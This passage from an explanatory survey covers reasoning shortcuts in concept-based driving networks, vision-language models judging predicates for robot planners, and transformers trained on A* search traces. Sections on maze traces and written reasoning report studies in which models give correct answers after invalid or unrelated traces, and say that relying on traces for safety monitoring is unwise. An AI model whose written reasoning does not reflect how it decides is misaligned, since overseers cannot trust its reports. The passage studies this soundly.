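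| The same, with a penalty for rarely changing a symbol | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Rules, with labels for decisions and symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, with the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Symbols learned from labels alone, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| No fixed rules, with labels for decisions and symbols | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Labelling the symbols improved the network's predictions of them by 21 points but made its decisions about three points worse. Without the labels, the network sometimes predicted the same set of symbols for every situation that led to a particular action. Anyone who judged the systems by their decisions alone would have picked one with poor symbols.

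The system in the last row learns how to combine the symbols and also uses some unnamed features. It did about as well as the others on both measures, but it can't guarantee that the car will obey a rule such as stopping at red lights.

The low scores are only partly due to shortcuts. Even with every symbol labelled, the network scored only about 60, so it also had trouble recognising things or learning from the labels.

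### What the labels mean

Some of the trouble comes from the labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows two BDD-OIA images with pedestrians, but only one is labelled "pedestrian". In the other, the pedestrians didn't cause the car to stop. The label therefore means something like "a pedestrian the car has to stop for", and a network that learned it perfectly would still ignore people on the pavement. That may be fine for the original rule, but not for a new rule about slowing down near people.

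Other labels depend on what happened a moment earlier. One image is labeled "rider" although the rider is already far away. The reason for the stop is clear only from previous frames, but the network processes one frame at a time.

Some symbols are also rare. The table of labels in the 2023 study lists 5,381 red lights but only 163 people. It also lists 5,255 riders but only 233 cars, so some rows may be in the wrong order. Many images of left turns lack the labels needed to justify the turn, and the network's symbols for left turns stayed poor even with full labelling.

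### What each remedy removes, and what it costs

The simple stop rule makes it possible to compare remedies exactly. The numbers assume that the training data includes all four situations.

| Remedy | Maps left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | |
| Label both symbols in one, two or all three stop situations | 9, 3 or 1 | People have to label the images |
| Also train on the ambulance rule | 4 | Needs decisions for a second task |
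| Require the symbols to distinguish all four situations | 6 | Needs a second network to rebuild the image |
| Use a separate detector for each object | 1 | Each detector must see only its own object |
| Report uncertainty about the symbols | 27 | Needs several networks or a more complex one |

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, but labelling 21 symbols in 16,000 images takes 336,000 yes-or-no judgements. Ruling out every shortcut may require examples of every possible combination of symbols, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong. The tutorial suggests that image models could supply the labels, but says they make mistakes with even basic concepts.

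A method that needs fewer labels compares new images with a few labelled examples of each symbol. In theory, it can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided the network places images of the same symbol close together, which is a strong assumption for crowded street scenes.

Adding the ambulance rule as another task leaves four maps, because the decision in an emergency depends only on whether there is a pedestrian. All four get the pedestrian symbol right, but three sometimes get the red light wrong when a pedestrian is present.

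The 2023 study shows how well this can work with handwritten digits. The training data contained only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network trained only to add can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and still get every sum right. But with the same misreadings, 1 × 3 becomes 0 × 4, which gives 0 instead of 3. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits was 0 when it trained on sums, 37.6 when it trained on products, and 99.8 when it trained on both.

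The tasks have to complement each other, though. In the tutorial's example, asking whether the first digit is larger than the second removes one shortcut but allows another. For a real car, it may be hard to find a natural second task that separates all the symbols, and people still have to label the decisions.

Suppose one detector receives only the part of the image showing the traffic light, and another receives only the part where a pedestrian might be. With no red light and no pedestrian, both detectors must output "no", because a "yes" from either would stop the car when it should go. When there is only a red light, the pedestrian detector still outputs "no", so the light detector must output "yes". By the same reasoning, the pedestrian detector must output "yes" when there is only a pedestrian. Of the 16 possible pairs of detectors, only the correct pair remains.

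In the two small tasks with complete data, processing each bit or digit separately reduced the share of networks with shortcuts from at least 83% to zero. This is harder with a street scene, because the objects must first be located, using either hand-drawn boxes or another detector, which makes its own mistakes. If both detectors receive the whole image, each can learn to detect what the other was meant to detect.

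Gaps in the data can also make shortcuts possible again. If pedestrians appear only at red lights, a pedestrian detector that always outputs "no" causes no wrong decisions in training, because the car must already stop for the light. The 2023 study found the same weakness in a digit task that used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The networks processed each digit separately. Two of the three systems scored over 98 on the sums, but none scored above 0.3 on the digits.

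Combining remedies helped there. With labels for just two of the ten digits, DeepProbLog's score for the digits stayed at 0.1. Adding the penalty for relying on too few symbols raised it to 88.0, and adding a third remedy, rebuilding the images, raised it to 96.2. But another system reached only 47.2 with all three, so a combination that works for one design may not work for another.

If the network has to reconstruct the image from its symbols, it can't use "red light only" for three different situations. It can still swap "red light only" with "pedestrian only", so six maps remain. Reconstructing a photograph of a street is also much harder than reconstructing a handwritten digit.

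Engineers can also change the rule by adding a fact, such as that a light is never red and green at once. If the network recognises green lights correctly, it can then no longer label a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. This works only if the data contains images of pedestrians at green lights and someone knows which fact to add. It doesn't work for tasks like addition, where nobody can change the rule.

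The tutorial lists four remedies that researchers have tested on BDD-OIA: full labels, a few reference examples, labels inferred from the decisions, and a penalty for using few combinations of symbols. None of them removed all the shortcuts.

### Networks that know which symbols are doubtful

BEARS, the method in the 2024 paper by Marconato and colleagues, is meant to show which symbols are affected by shortcuts, rather than to remove every shortcut. It trains several networks on the same decisions and rewards each new one for predicting different symbols from the earlier ones. One network may label every pedestrian a red light and another may label every red light a pedestrian, while both recognise green lights correctly. Their average prediction is then uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights.

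A single network that predicts each symbol independently can't express this properly. If it gives both "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 50%, it implies a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that neither is present, so the car might go. With BEARS, each network predicts with high confidence that one of the two is present, so the average decision is still to stop.

The researchers measured the average gap between how confident the system was and how often it was right. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's gap for all the symbols together was 84 percentage points, and BEARS reduced it to 58. For the symbols that determine whether to go forward or stop, the gap fell from 75 points to 14. The overall gap of 58 points is still too large for users to trust the system's overall confidence.

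BEARS needs five to ten networks, and training time grows in proportion to their number. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses one network that fills in the symbols step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. According to the tutorial, NeSyDM matches or beats BEARS at estimating uncertainty.

Knowing which symbols are doubtful can also reduce the number of labels needed. In a test with simple coloured shapes, the researchers requested labels where BEARS was least certain. After 50 requests, the system recognised more than 90% of the symbols correctly, compared with about 75% when the requests were random or based on an ordinary network's confidence.

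### Why keep symbols in a driving system?

A network trained end to end can map camera images directly to steering. It has no symbols that could acquire the wrong meaning, and shortcuts don't matter anyway to someone who cares only about decisions on familiar roads. But an engineer can't inspect a list of the objects it recognised, or replace only the driving rule when the car becomes an ambulance.

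Explicit symbols also let engineers use a mathematical proof to check whether the trained system satisfies a statement such as "this car always stops when there is a pedestrian". But if the network mislabels pedestrians as red lights, the proof doesn't show that the car stops for real pedestrians. Engineers therefore need to test the symbols separately, using images that people have labelled with what they show.

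Real images make such tests difficult because researchers can't easily control which combinations appear. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduces SDD-OIA, a version of BDD-OIA with computer-generated traffic scenes. It uses the same symbols and rules, but because a program generates the scenes, researchers know exactly what is in each one. They can leave certain combinations out of training or test the symbols under the ambulance rule.

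*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) uses SDD-OIA to compare explicit rules with direct training of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model didn't learn the driving rules well when it was trained to go straight from images to decisions. Decisions were best when the model was trained to recognise the symbols and a separate program applied the rules.

Even then, its accuracy on the symbols rose from 0% to only 37.3%, and to 31.9% on unfamiliar kinds of scene. The 0% score suggests a strict standard, in which an image counted as correct only if every symbol was right. In another test, the researchers deliberately corrupted the symbols, and the decisions got worse as the errors increased. The system's decisions therefore depend on the symbols, and better recognition should improve its driving decisions.

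## Robots that use vision-language models to decide which symbols are true

The driving systems had to learn what "red light" looks like from labelled training images. Researchers can now send a picture to a vision-language model and ask whether the light is red. These models have already learned from huge numbers of images and texts, so researchers don't have to train a new recogniser for each symbol. A robot could use them to get the kind of facts that Shakey could get from its cameras only in bare rooms with plain boxes.

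In many systems from 2024 to 2026, a vision-language model proposes symbols or judges whether they are true, a planner works out the steps, and a *skill*, such as grasping or wiping, carries out each step. A skill can be a trained network, but in the three main studies below, either people programmed the skills or a simulator skipped the movements. The results are therefore mostly about perception and planning.

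### Opening two windows

Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, built a benchmark for this design. In one of its household examples, a simulated robot has to make sure that two windows are open. People wrote the PDDL model, in which opening something requires that it is within reach, that it is closed and that the robot's hand is empty. The system then works in a loop:

1. A template turns each possible fact into a question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the vision-language model answers yes or no from the camera image.
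2. The planner Fast Downward uses the answers to make a plan.
3. Before each action, the program checks the preconditions with new questions.
4. The simulator carries out the action.
5. The program checks the effects in the same way. If any answer differs from what the plan requires, it reads the whole state again and makes a new plan.

Suppose window 1 is already open and window 2, on the other side of the room, is closed. The right plan is to go to window 2 and open it. If the model wrongly classifies window 1 as closed because the panes line up with the frame and it detects no gap, the planner adds a first step, "open window 1".

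The precondition check doesn't catch the mistake about window 1, because the same model makes the same judgement. The simulator rejects the action because the window is already open, so nothing in the room changes. The researchers set the models to give the same output for the same input, so reading the same picture again doesn't help. The robot can keep trying to open window 1 and never get to window 2.

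The opposite mistake can end a task at once. In a Blocksworld example, the model wrongly classifies an orange block as not being on top of its column. The planner then rules out the move it needs, finds no other plan and stops.

Merler and colleagues added a note about the failed action and the earlier answers to the next round of questions, but this didn't significantly reduce such failures.

### Judge or planner?

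ViPlan compares using a vision-language model to decide which symbols are true with the simpler approach of using it as the planner. As the planner, the model receives the picture, the goal and the list of actions in words, and chooses what to do. It chooses again after every action, so it can also react to failures.

The Blocksworld problems have three to six coloured blocks and need 3 to 15 moves. The household tasks, such as sorting books or packing food, need 4 to 15 actions. There are 25 tasks at each of three levels of difficulty. Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full comparison on the best five, with four versions of each method. These are the average shares of tasks solved:

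| Tasks | Model as judge | Model as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple | 67% | 22% |
| Blocksworld, medium | 47% | 6% |
| Blocksworld, hard | 24% | 1% |
| **Blocksworld, all** | **46%** | **9%** |
| Household, simple | 11% | 58% |
| Household, medium | 1% | 27% |
| Household, hard | 3% | 18% |
| **Household, all** | **5%** | **34%** |

In Blocksworld, the stronger models can read most of the facts almost perfectly but are bad at keeping track of the blocks over many moves, so the planner does that. When the models planned for themselves, they often tried to move a block that had another on top of it.

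The household facts are harder for the models to judge. It is often debatable whether one object is "next to" another or "within reach", and even the best models got fewer than 90% of the answers right for these facts and for "open". The robot also sees only part of the room, so the simulator supplied both methods with the facts about everything out of view.

A model that plans directly can rely on what it knows about housework instead of what it sees. Merler and colleagues tested this by giving one model, InternVL3.5 38B, a blank image in place of every picture. As a planner, it still solved 24% of the household tasks, the same as with pictures, but its score in Blocksworld fell from 16% to 4%. As a judge, it solved nothing in either setting. In this test, the text included the goal, the rules for each action and the facts about hidden objects, so the planner hardly needed to see the room.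 Its advantage in the household tasks therefore doesn't show that it perceives the room better.

GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, showed the same pattern. On the Blocksworld problems it solved 69% as a judge and 13% as a planner, while on the household tasks it solved 5% as a judge and 55% as a planner. Stronger models have come out since, so these percentages may be out of date. Writing out reasoning before each answer did not consistently help, and in one version of the direct method it lowered the household score from 39% to 23%.

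In an earlier comparison involving a system called DKPrompt, the symbolic method did much better on five household tasks. Merler and colleagues point out that only the symbolic system in that study could replan when something went wrong.

### How small errors add up

Small error rates compound here, as they did with Latplan's unstable bits. If errors are independent, a model that judges each fact correctly 98% of the time has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of reading a 30-fact state without error. A ViPlan task can require up to 120 answers from the model.

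| Each answer is right | All 30 right | All 120 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 4% | less than 0.001% |
| 98% | 55% | 9% |
| 99% | 74% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 89% |

The real results don't follow this calculation exactly. On the hard Blocksworld problems, InternVL3 78B gave the right answer 98% of the time and solved 56% of the problems. Qwen2.5-VL 72B was right 97% of the time but solved only 4%.

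A model can have high average accuracy and still be unreliable on the facts its actions depend on. In Blocksworld with three blocks and four columns, there are 45 facts to read (leaving out facts that relate a thing to itself), and 24 of them are about which column is left or right of another. No action depends on those 24, so errors in them do no harm. Every move depends on whether a block is on top of its column, which is the question models answered least accurately.

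The errors also aren't independent. If they are concentrated in a few confusing pictures, the model reads more of the other states perfectly than the calculation predicts. But asking again about a confusing picture, such as the one of window 1, is likely to produce the same error.

*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) also found that models answered some kinds of question better than others. They identified the objects in a scene very reliably but had much more trouble with the relations between them. The program queries the model about relations only after listing the objects, so an error in the list carries over to the relations.

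The planner could also take the model's uncertainty into account. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes RoVLaP, which gets a probability for each fact instead of a yes or no, updates it with new observations and uses it to plan. If the model gave "window 1 is open" a probability of 40%, such a planner could have the robot take a closer look before trying to open it. After applying known constraints, such as that two facts can't both be true, RoVLaP treats most facts as independent, which can make it overcautious when the constraints miss a connection.

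### Learning predicates by trial and error

People choose the predicates in ViPlan, whereas in *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) a vision-language model invents them as short Python programs. For example, the program that decides whether the robot is holding a block first checks the gripper. If the fingers are open, the answer is no. Otherwise, the program crops the picture to the robot and the block and queries the model. Other predicates, such as whether two plates hold the same number of blocks, are calculated from existing ones.

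The robot gets no demonstrations. It starts with skills whose preconditions and effects are mostly blank, makes plans with them and sees which plans fail. The model then compares situations where a skill worked with situations where it failed, and proposes predicates that might explain the difference. The program keeps a small set of predicates that predicts successes and failures well. Once it has found enough working plans, it also takes into account how quickly the planner can find them. In one run of a coffee-making task, the robot began with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds it had none, using nine of 46 candidate predicates.

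The researchers tested the method in five simulated settings, on tasks with more objects and harder goals than in training. In Cover, the robot puts blocks on marked areas. Cover Heavy adds blocks too heavy to lift, and the robot has to recognise when a goal is impossible. In Balance, a machine starts only if both plates hold the same number of blocks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over five runs of 50 tasks.

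| Setting | Training tasks | VisualPredicator | Predicates written by people | Object measurements only | No new predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Blocks | 20 | 96 | 94 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Cover Heavy | 10 | 97 | 100 | 46 | 36.7 |
| Coffee | 5 | 65.3 | 99.3 | 68 | 0 |
| Balance | 10 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 25.3 |

The fifth column shows results for a version that also invents predicates, but only from measurements such as an object's position. It doesn't ask the model about pictures or build on other predicates. This version did slightly better than the full method in Coffee and much worse in three other settings. VisualPredicator also beat ViLa, in which a vision-language model plans directly, and MAPLE, which uses reinforcement learning. ViLa often tried to pick up a block the robot was already holding.

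For these scores, the robot could try up to eight plans for each task, or 100 in Coffee, and a task counted as solved if any of them worked.

Liang and colleagues also had to help the model with perception. They had planned to distinguish light blocks from heavy ones by material, such as wood and metal, but the model couldn't tell the materials apart reliably, so they used colours instead. The model couldn't judge whether the coffee jug was full either, so they supplied that fact.

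### Learning predicates from demonstrations

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, use a few demonstrations instead of trial and error. Their system, pix2pred, receives pictures taken before and after each step, along with the names of the skills and objects. A vision-language model suggests predicates, often more than 100, including synonyms and opposites, and then judges whether each is true in each picture.

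The program builds a small set of predicates by adding one at a time. At each step it learns preconditions and effects from the demonstrations and keeps the predicate that helps the planner most. The selection also leaves out many predicates that the vision-language model can't judge consistently. In the simulated tests, a fact could become a precondition if it held in at least 80% of the examples, so an occasional wrong answer wouldn't rule it out. Without the selection stage, the system solved no tasks.

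The researchers tested it on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, after training it on pictures taken by people doing the tasks themselves. Each task had five variations, such as a different room or a new goal, with three attempts at each. They compared it with a version of ViLa that was given the same demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | pix2pred | ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and wipe a table | 6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
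| Make juice with a machine | 10 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

An attempt counted as a success if the system produced a correct plan, so the results table doesn't show how often Spot finished the job. In the hardest cleaning variation, the eraser was in a narrow bin. Spot had to tip it out, wipe the table and put the eraser back, a combination that no demonstration contained.

In simulation, pix2pred learned from 3 to 12 demonstrations and did better than earlier methods in four of five sets of tasks. It did about as well as ViLa in a kitchen task with only two steps. In a burger-making game, about half of the test tasks started with something in the robot's hand, which never happened in training. ViLa tried to pick up another item without putting the first one down. Pix2pred had invented a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner put the item down first.

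All of pix2pred's failures on the real Spot robot came from misread predicates rather than bad rules. The vision-language model could not reliably tell whether a cup was under the right valve of the juicer, so the researchers marked and labelled the areas on the table. Spot's cameras also can't see its hand, so people supplied the predicates about holding things. Each new task also requires someone to describe every relevant object clearly.

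*ExoPredicator* (2025) continues this work with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more complex rules about how the world changes, but it simplifies perception to focus on those rules.

### Robots that write their next step

Another approach is to train a vision-language model on recordings of robots so that it turns pictures and instructions into movements. The resulting *vision-language-action model* does not use a list of symbols. Some of these models also output text describing what the robot is about to do.

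*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how this works in a model called π0.5. The model first predicts a short piece of text for the next subtask from the picture and the overall instruction. It then uses the picture and that text to choose its movements. If *o* is the picture, *c* the instruction, *s* the subtask and *a* the movements, the two stages are

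*p*(*s* | *o*, *c*) and then *π*(*a* | *o*, *s*).

The model learns to write subtasks from recordings in which each short stretch of action has a description.

VLM2VLA, the model in *Actions as Language* (2025), writes out the subtask, a description of how the gripper should move, and then the motor commands as lists of numbers. *τ0-VLA* (2026) presents a model that can use extra computation to choose a subtask. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), it does this partly by searching with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The survey also describes MEM, which keeps a written summary of past events.

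Vision-language models that describe steps in text don't need a person to list predicates or write an action model, and they can include steps for which nobody has defined a symbol. But their text has no fixed list of preconditions and effects, so a planner can't check that one step makes the next possible.

### What a person can check

| Record | What it allows a person to check | What it leaves out |
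|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers and a symbolic plan | Whether each fact matches the picture, and which later step needs it | How the skill moves the arm |
| Invented predicates and learned rules | The same, and whether the rules make sense | Whether the model will recognise the predicates in a new room |
| A written subtask | Whether the next step is sensible, and whether the robot does it | Which facts the choice depended on |

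In the window example, a person who reads the record can find the wrong answer and see that it led to the first step. If they correct that one fact, the planner will drop the step. An end-to-end model might write only "open the left window". An onlooker could see that the window was already open, but the text wouldn't show whether the model had misjudged the window, misunderstood the instruction or made some other mistake.

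Learned rules can reveal problems before the robot moves. In Cover Heavy, VisualPredicator learned one rule saying that the robot can pick up a block if its hand is empty and the block is black. The rule works there because colour indicates weight. Anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail with a heavy black block. Latplan's numbered bits would have hidden this problem, but the model's predicates have ordinary names, and in this case the name "black" matches what the predicate detects.

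When a robot writes down its subtask, the easiest check is whether its actions match the text. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a mismatch between the written plan and the physical result a "faithfulness gap". For example, anyone watching can see the gap if the text is about a cup and the arm picks up a spoon.

It is harder to tell whether the text influenced the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates this question from whether writing the text improves performance. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tests for this influence by making a robot model act after only some of its written steps. If the movement is the same as the one produced after all the steps, the remaining steps probably had little effect.

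## Transformers trained to write out a search

It is easier to study how written steps influence a decision with mazes than with robots, because a standard search program can log its steps and a checker can confirm or reject each line. Several groups have trained *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models, to write such a log before giving a route.

### A search written as text

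A* is a search algorithm from 1968. For each square of a maze, it adds the number of steps from the start, *g*, to an estimate of the steps still to go, *h*. The usual estimate counts the columns and rows between the square and the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore and always picks the one with the lowest total, *g* + *h*.

Here is a maze of nine squares with a start (S), a goal (G) and one wall (#), followed by the trace that A* leaves:

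```
.  .  .
.  .  .
S  #  G

create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
create 1 2 c3 c3
create 2 1 c3 c1
close  2 1 c3 c1
create 2 2 c4 c2
create 2 0 c4 c0
close  2 0 c4 c0
```

A `create` line puts a square on the list, and a `close` line marks it as explored. The first two numbers are the column and row, counted from zero at the bottom left, and the last two are *g* and *h*. The middle square, (1, 1), has a total of 2 + 2 = 4, while the top-left square, (0, 2), has 2 + 4 = 6. A* therefore explores the middle square and never explores the top row. Once it closes the goal, it can read off the route: up, right, right, down.

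In 2024, Lucas Lehnert and colleagues trained a transformer called Searchformer on traces of this kind. They claimed that it became "more optimal" than A* because its traces were shorter. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) criticises this claim. A* already guarantees the shortest route, and a shorter trace would be evidence of a more efficient search only if its lines were legal search steps.

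### Checking each line

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested Searchformer's own models and found many correct routes that came after invalid traces. They then trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 squares.

Their validator reads a trace from the top and keeps its own list of squares. It rejects the trace if a line refers to a wall, creates a square that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a square that isn't on the list. The trace must also reach the goal and lead to the route the transformer gives. If we deleted `create 2 1 c3 c1` from the example, the next line would be invalid, because (2, 1) would not be on the list. The researchers don't check whether the search is optimal, so a valid trace may explore squares in an order A* wouldn't choose.

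The researchers trained transformers on 500,000 mazes in three ways. One transformer saw only the correct routes, and another saw a correct trace before each route. A third saw each correct route after a *swapped* trace, taken from a different maze. They repeated the last two with a second type of maze. Wilson mazes have no loops, while Searchformer-style mazes have walls scattered at random. The table shows how often the transformer gave a working route, as a percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type.

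| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Depth-first (long corridors) | Drunkard's walk (open caves) | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

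The transformers trained on swapped traces wrote out a search of a different maze, then produced a working route through the maze they were given. None of their traces were valid. The large advantage on Searchformer-style mazes also appeared in a second training run, at 86.8% against 64.9%.

When the normal Wilson model solved a maze correctly, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. The share was lower on harder mazes. In a separate test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The model solved only 81 of 500 mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 42 of those 81 solutions (51.8%) had valid traces.

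The length of a trace was also a poor guide to difficulty outside the training data. On Wilson mazes, the model wrote longer traces for mazes that took A* more searching, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was 0.02. The model solved five of 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A* needs very little searching, and it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

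### Rewarding only the route

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and ignores the text before it. Valmeekam and colleagues did the same with their maze models. These are the results on the type of maze each model was trained on:

| Model | Correct routes, before → after | Valid traces among correct routes, before → after |
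|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

In the third row, the share of all mazes with both a correct route and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, so the model lost some of its valid traces as well as adding new solutions with invalid ones. The Wilson model didn't lose valid traces, so this kind of training doesn't always damage them, but it does nothing to keep them valid.

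### What the swapped traces leave open

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a trace isn't what makes it useful, and that it is unwise to rely on traces for monitoring in safety-critical settings. The swapped traces show that meaning is unnecessary for the gain in their mazes, but a model trained on correct traces may still use the content of its traces.

A model trained on swapped traces can't get the route from its trace, so it has to work out the route internally. Transformers can do this. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that changing a network's internal features for the connections between squares can make it choose a path as if it were in a different maze. The irrelevant trace may help by letting the model do more computation before it answers. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the language model Kimi got 27.3% of a set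 of addition problems right when it answered immediately, and 35.6% when 50 meaningless counting tokens came between the question and the answer.

A model trained on correct traces could instead read the route off the squares it has closed. One test would be to edit its trace so that the search goes along the top row of the maze, then see whether the route changes too. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report such a test, but they do report that, across all five types of maze, about 8% of the normal Wilson model's answers contained a legal search that led to a different route from the one it gave. In those cases, the model can't simply have copied the route from the search. In another 43%, the trace was valid and the route matched it, which would happen whether the model read the route off the trace or worked out the two separately.

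Their experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, counts against their conclusion. They trained it on Wilson mazes with traces in English and tested it on other types of maze.

| Training traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The researchers call these results largely consistent with the others because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than Qwen3-8B did before any maze training, when it solved about 1% of the Wilson mazes. But training on routes alone did slightly better than training on swapped traces, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces raised the score on depth-first mazes by 21 points, and every correct route there had a valid trace, but they lowered the score on the caves.

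### Longer calculations

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the maze study, suggests when meaning matters. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial school maths problems that needed at most 15 operations. A typical problem gives facts about the animals in a marsh and the organs in each animal, then asks for a total. A program can check whether each step of the solution uses the right quantities.

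| Training traces | 4 operations | 10 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None | 100% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped | 100% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

Answering zero every time would score about 15%, so the last two models were close to guessing on the longest problems. Swapped traces were worse than none. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes only changed the layout of a fixed grid, while longer maths problems need more steps in sequence than a network can do without writing some of them down. The scrambled traces are never valid, but the model does much better with them than without any trace. A trace can therefore contain useful calculation that a reader can't follow.

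The model trained on correct traces also reached correct answers through invalid traces. This happened in 31.6% of its correct answers on problems with 23 operations, and about half of those traces looked valid until the program compared them with the problem. For example, if a marsh has 21 manatees and each has 21 salivary glands, a step that uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands per manatee still produces the right result. In other cases, the model later multiplied a wrong number by zero, so the error didn't affect the answer.

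### Editing what a model has written

Researchers have edited the written reasoning of other models and found that the text often influences the answer. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose its move again.

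| Deleted text | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0–2.1% |
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Final decision and everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 0–1.2% |
| Final decision and only the deeper lookahead for the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

The models needed the text about their chosen move but hardly used what they had written about later moves, so a reader who took the long lookahead as the reason for the move would usually be mistaken. The experiment doesn't quite show that the models used their short evaluations either, because those paragraphs also name the move, and a model might pick from the moves named in the text.

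*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) is closer to the maze experiments. It studies transformers trained on logs of searches that return to an earlier point after a dead end. The right decision depends only on the current state, but the transformers often made different decisions about the same state when the earlier text differed. So they did use the trace, including parts that should have been irrelevant.

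*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) took two models and swapped written arithmetic traces between two versions of each. Giving the weaker version the stronger version's traces raised accuracy by 7 points in one model and 4 in the other. This is weaker evidence because the traces included the final answers, which the models may have copied.

How transformers use their written steps also depends on the task. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), small transformers relied on their written steps in a clear sequence when a problem required looking up one fact and using it to find another. The same analysis found no clear link between particular steps and the answer when the task was sorting or comparing numbers.

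### Frontier models against classical planners

For years, language models were bad at planning, no matter what they wrote before the plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) shows how much this has changed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new PDDL problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including blocks-world problems with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt and no tools, while each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. They also replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner.

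| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

VAL, the checker that Krarup and colleagues used for their contrastive plans, confirmed that every plan counted here was valid. Some had hundreds of steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

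The results vary by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. It recognised four of the domains despite their random names, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. In the other four, it solved all but seven of the 141 problems it had solved with ordinary names.

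The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. Planners also remain much better at finding the shortest plan.

A planner can still improve a language model's results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that on PlanBench, an easier set of problems, GPT-5.4 did much better as part of a system built around PDDL than alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems either way.

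Smaller models seem to be weak at a particular part of planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on eight types of planning question. The scores fit a formula with two separate abilities:

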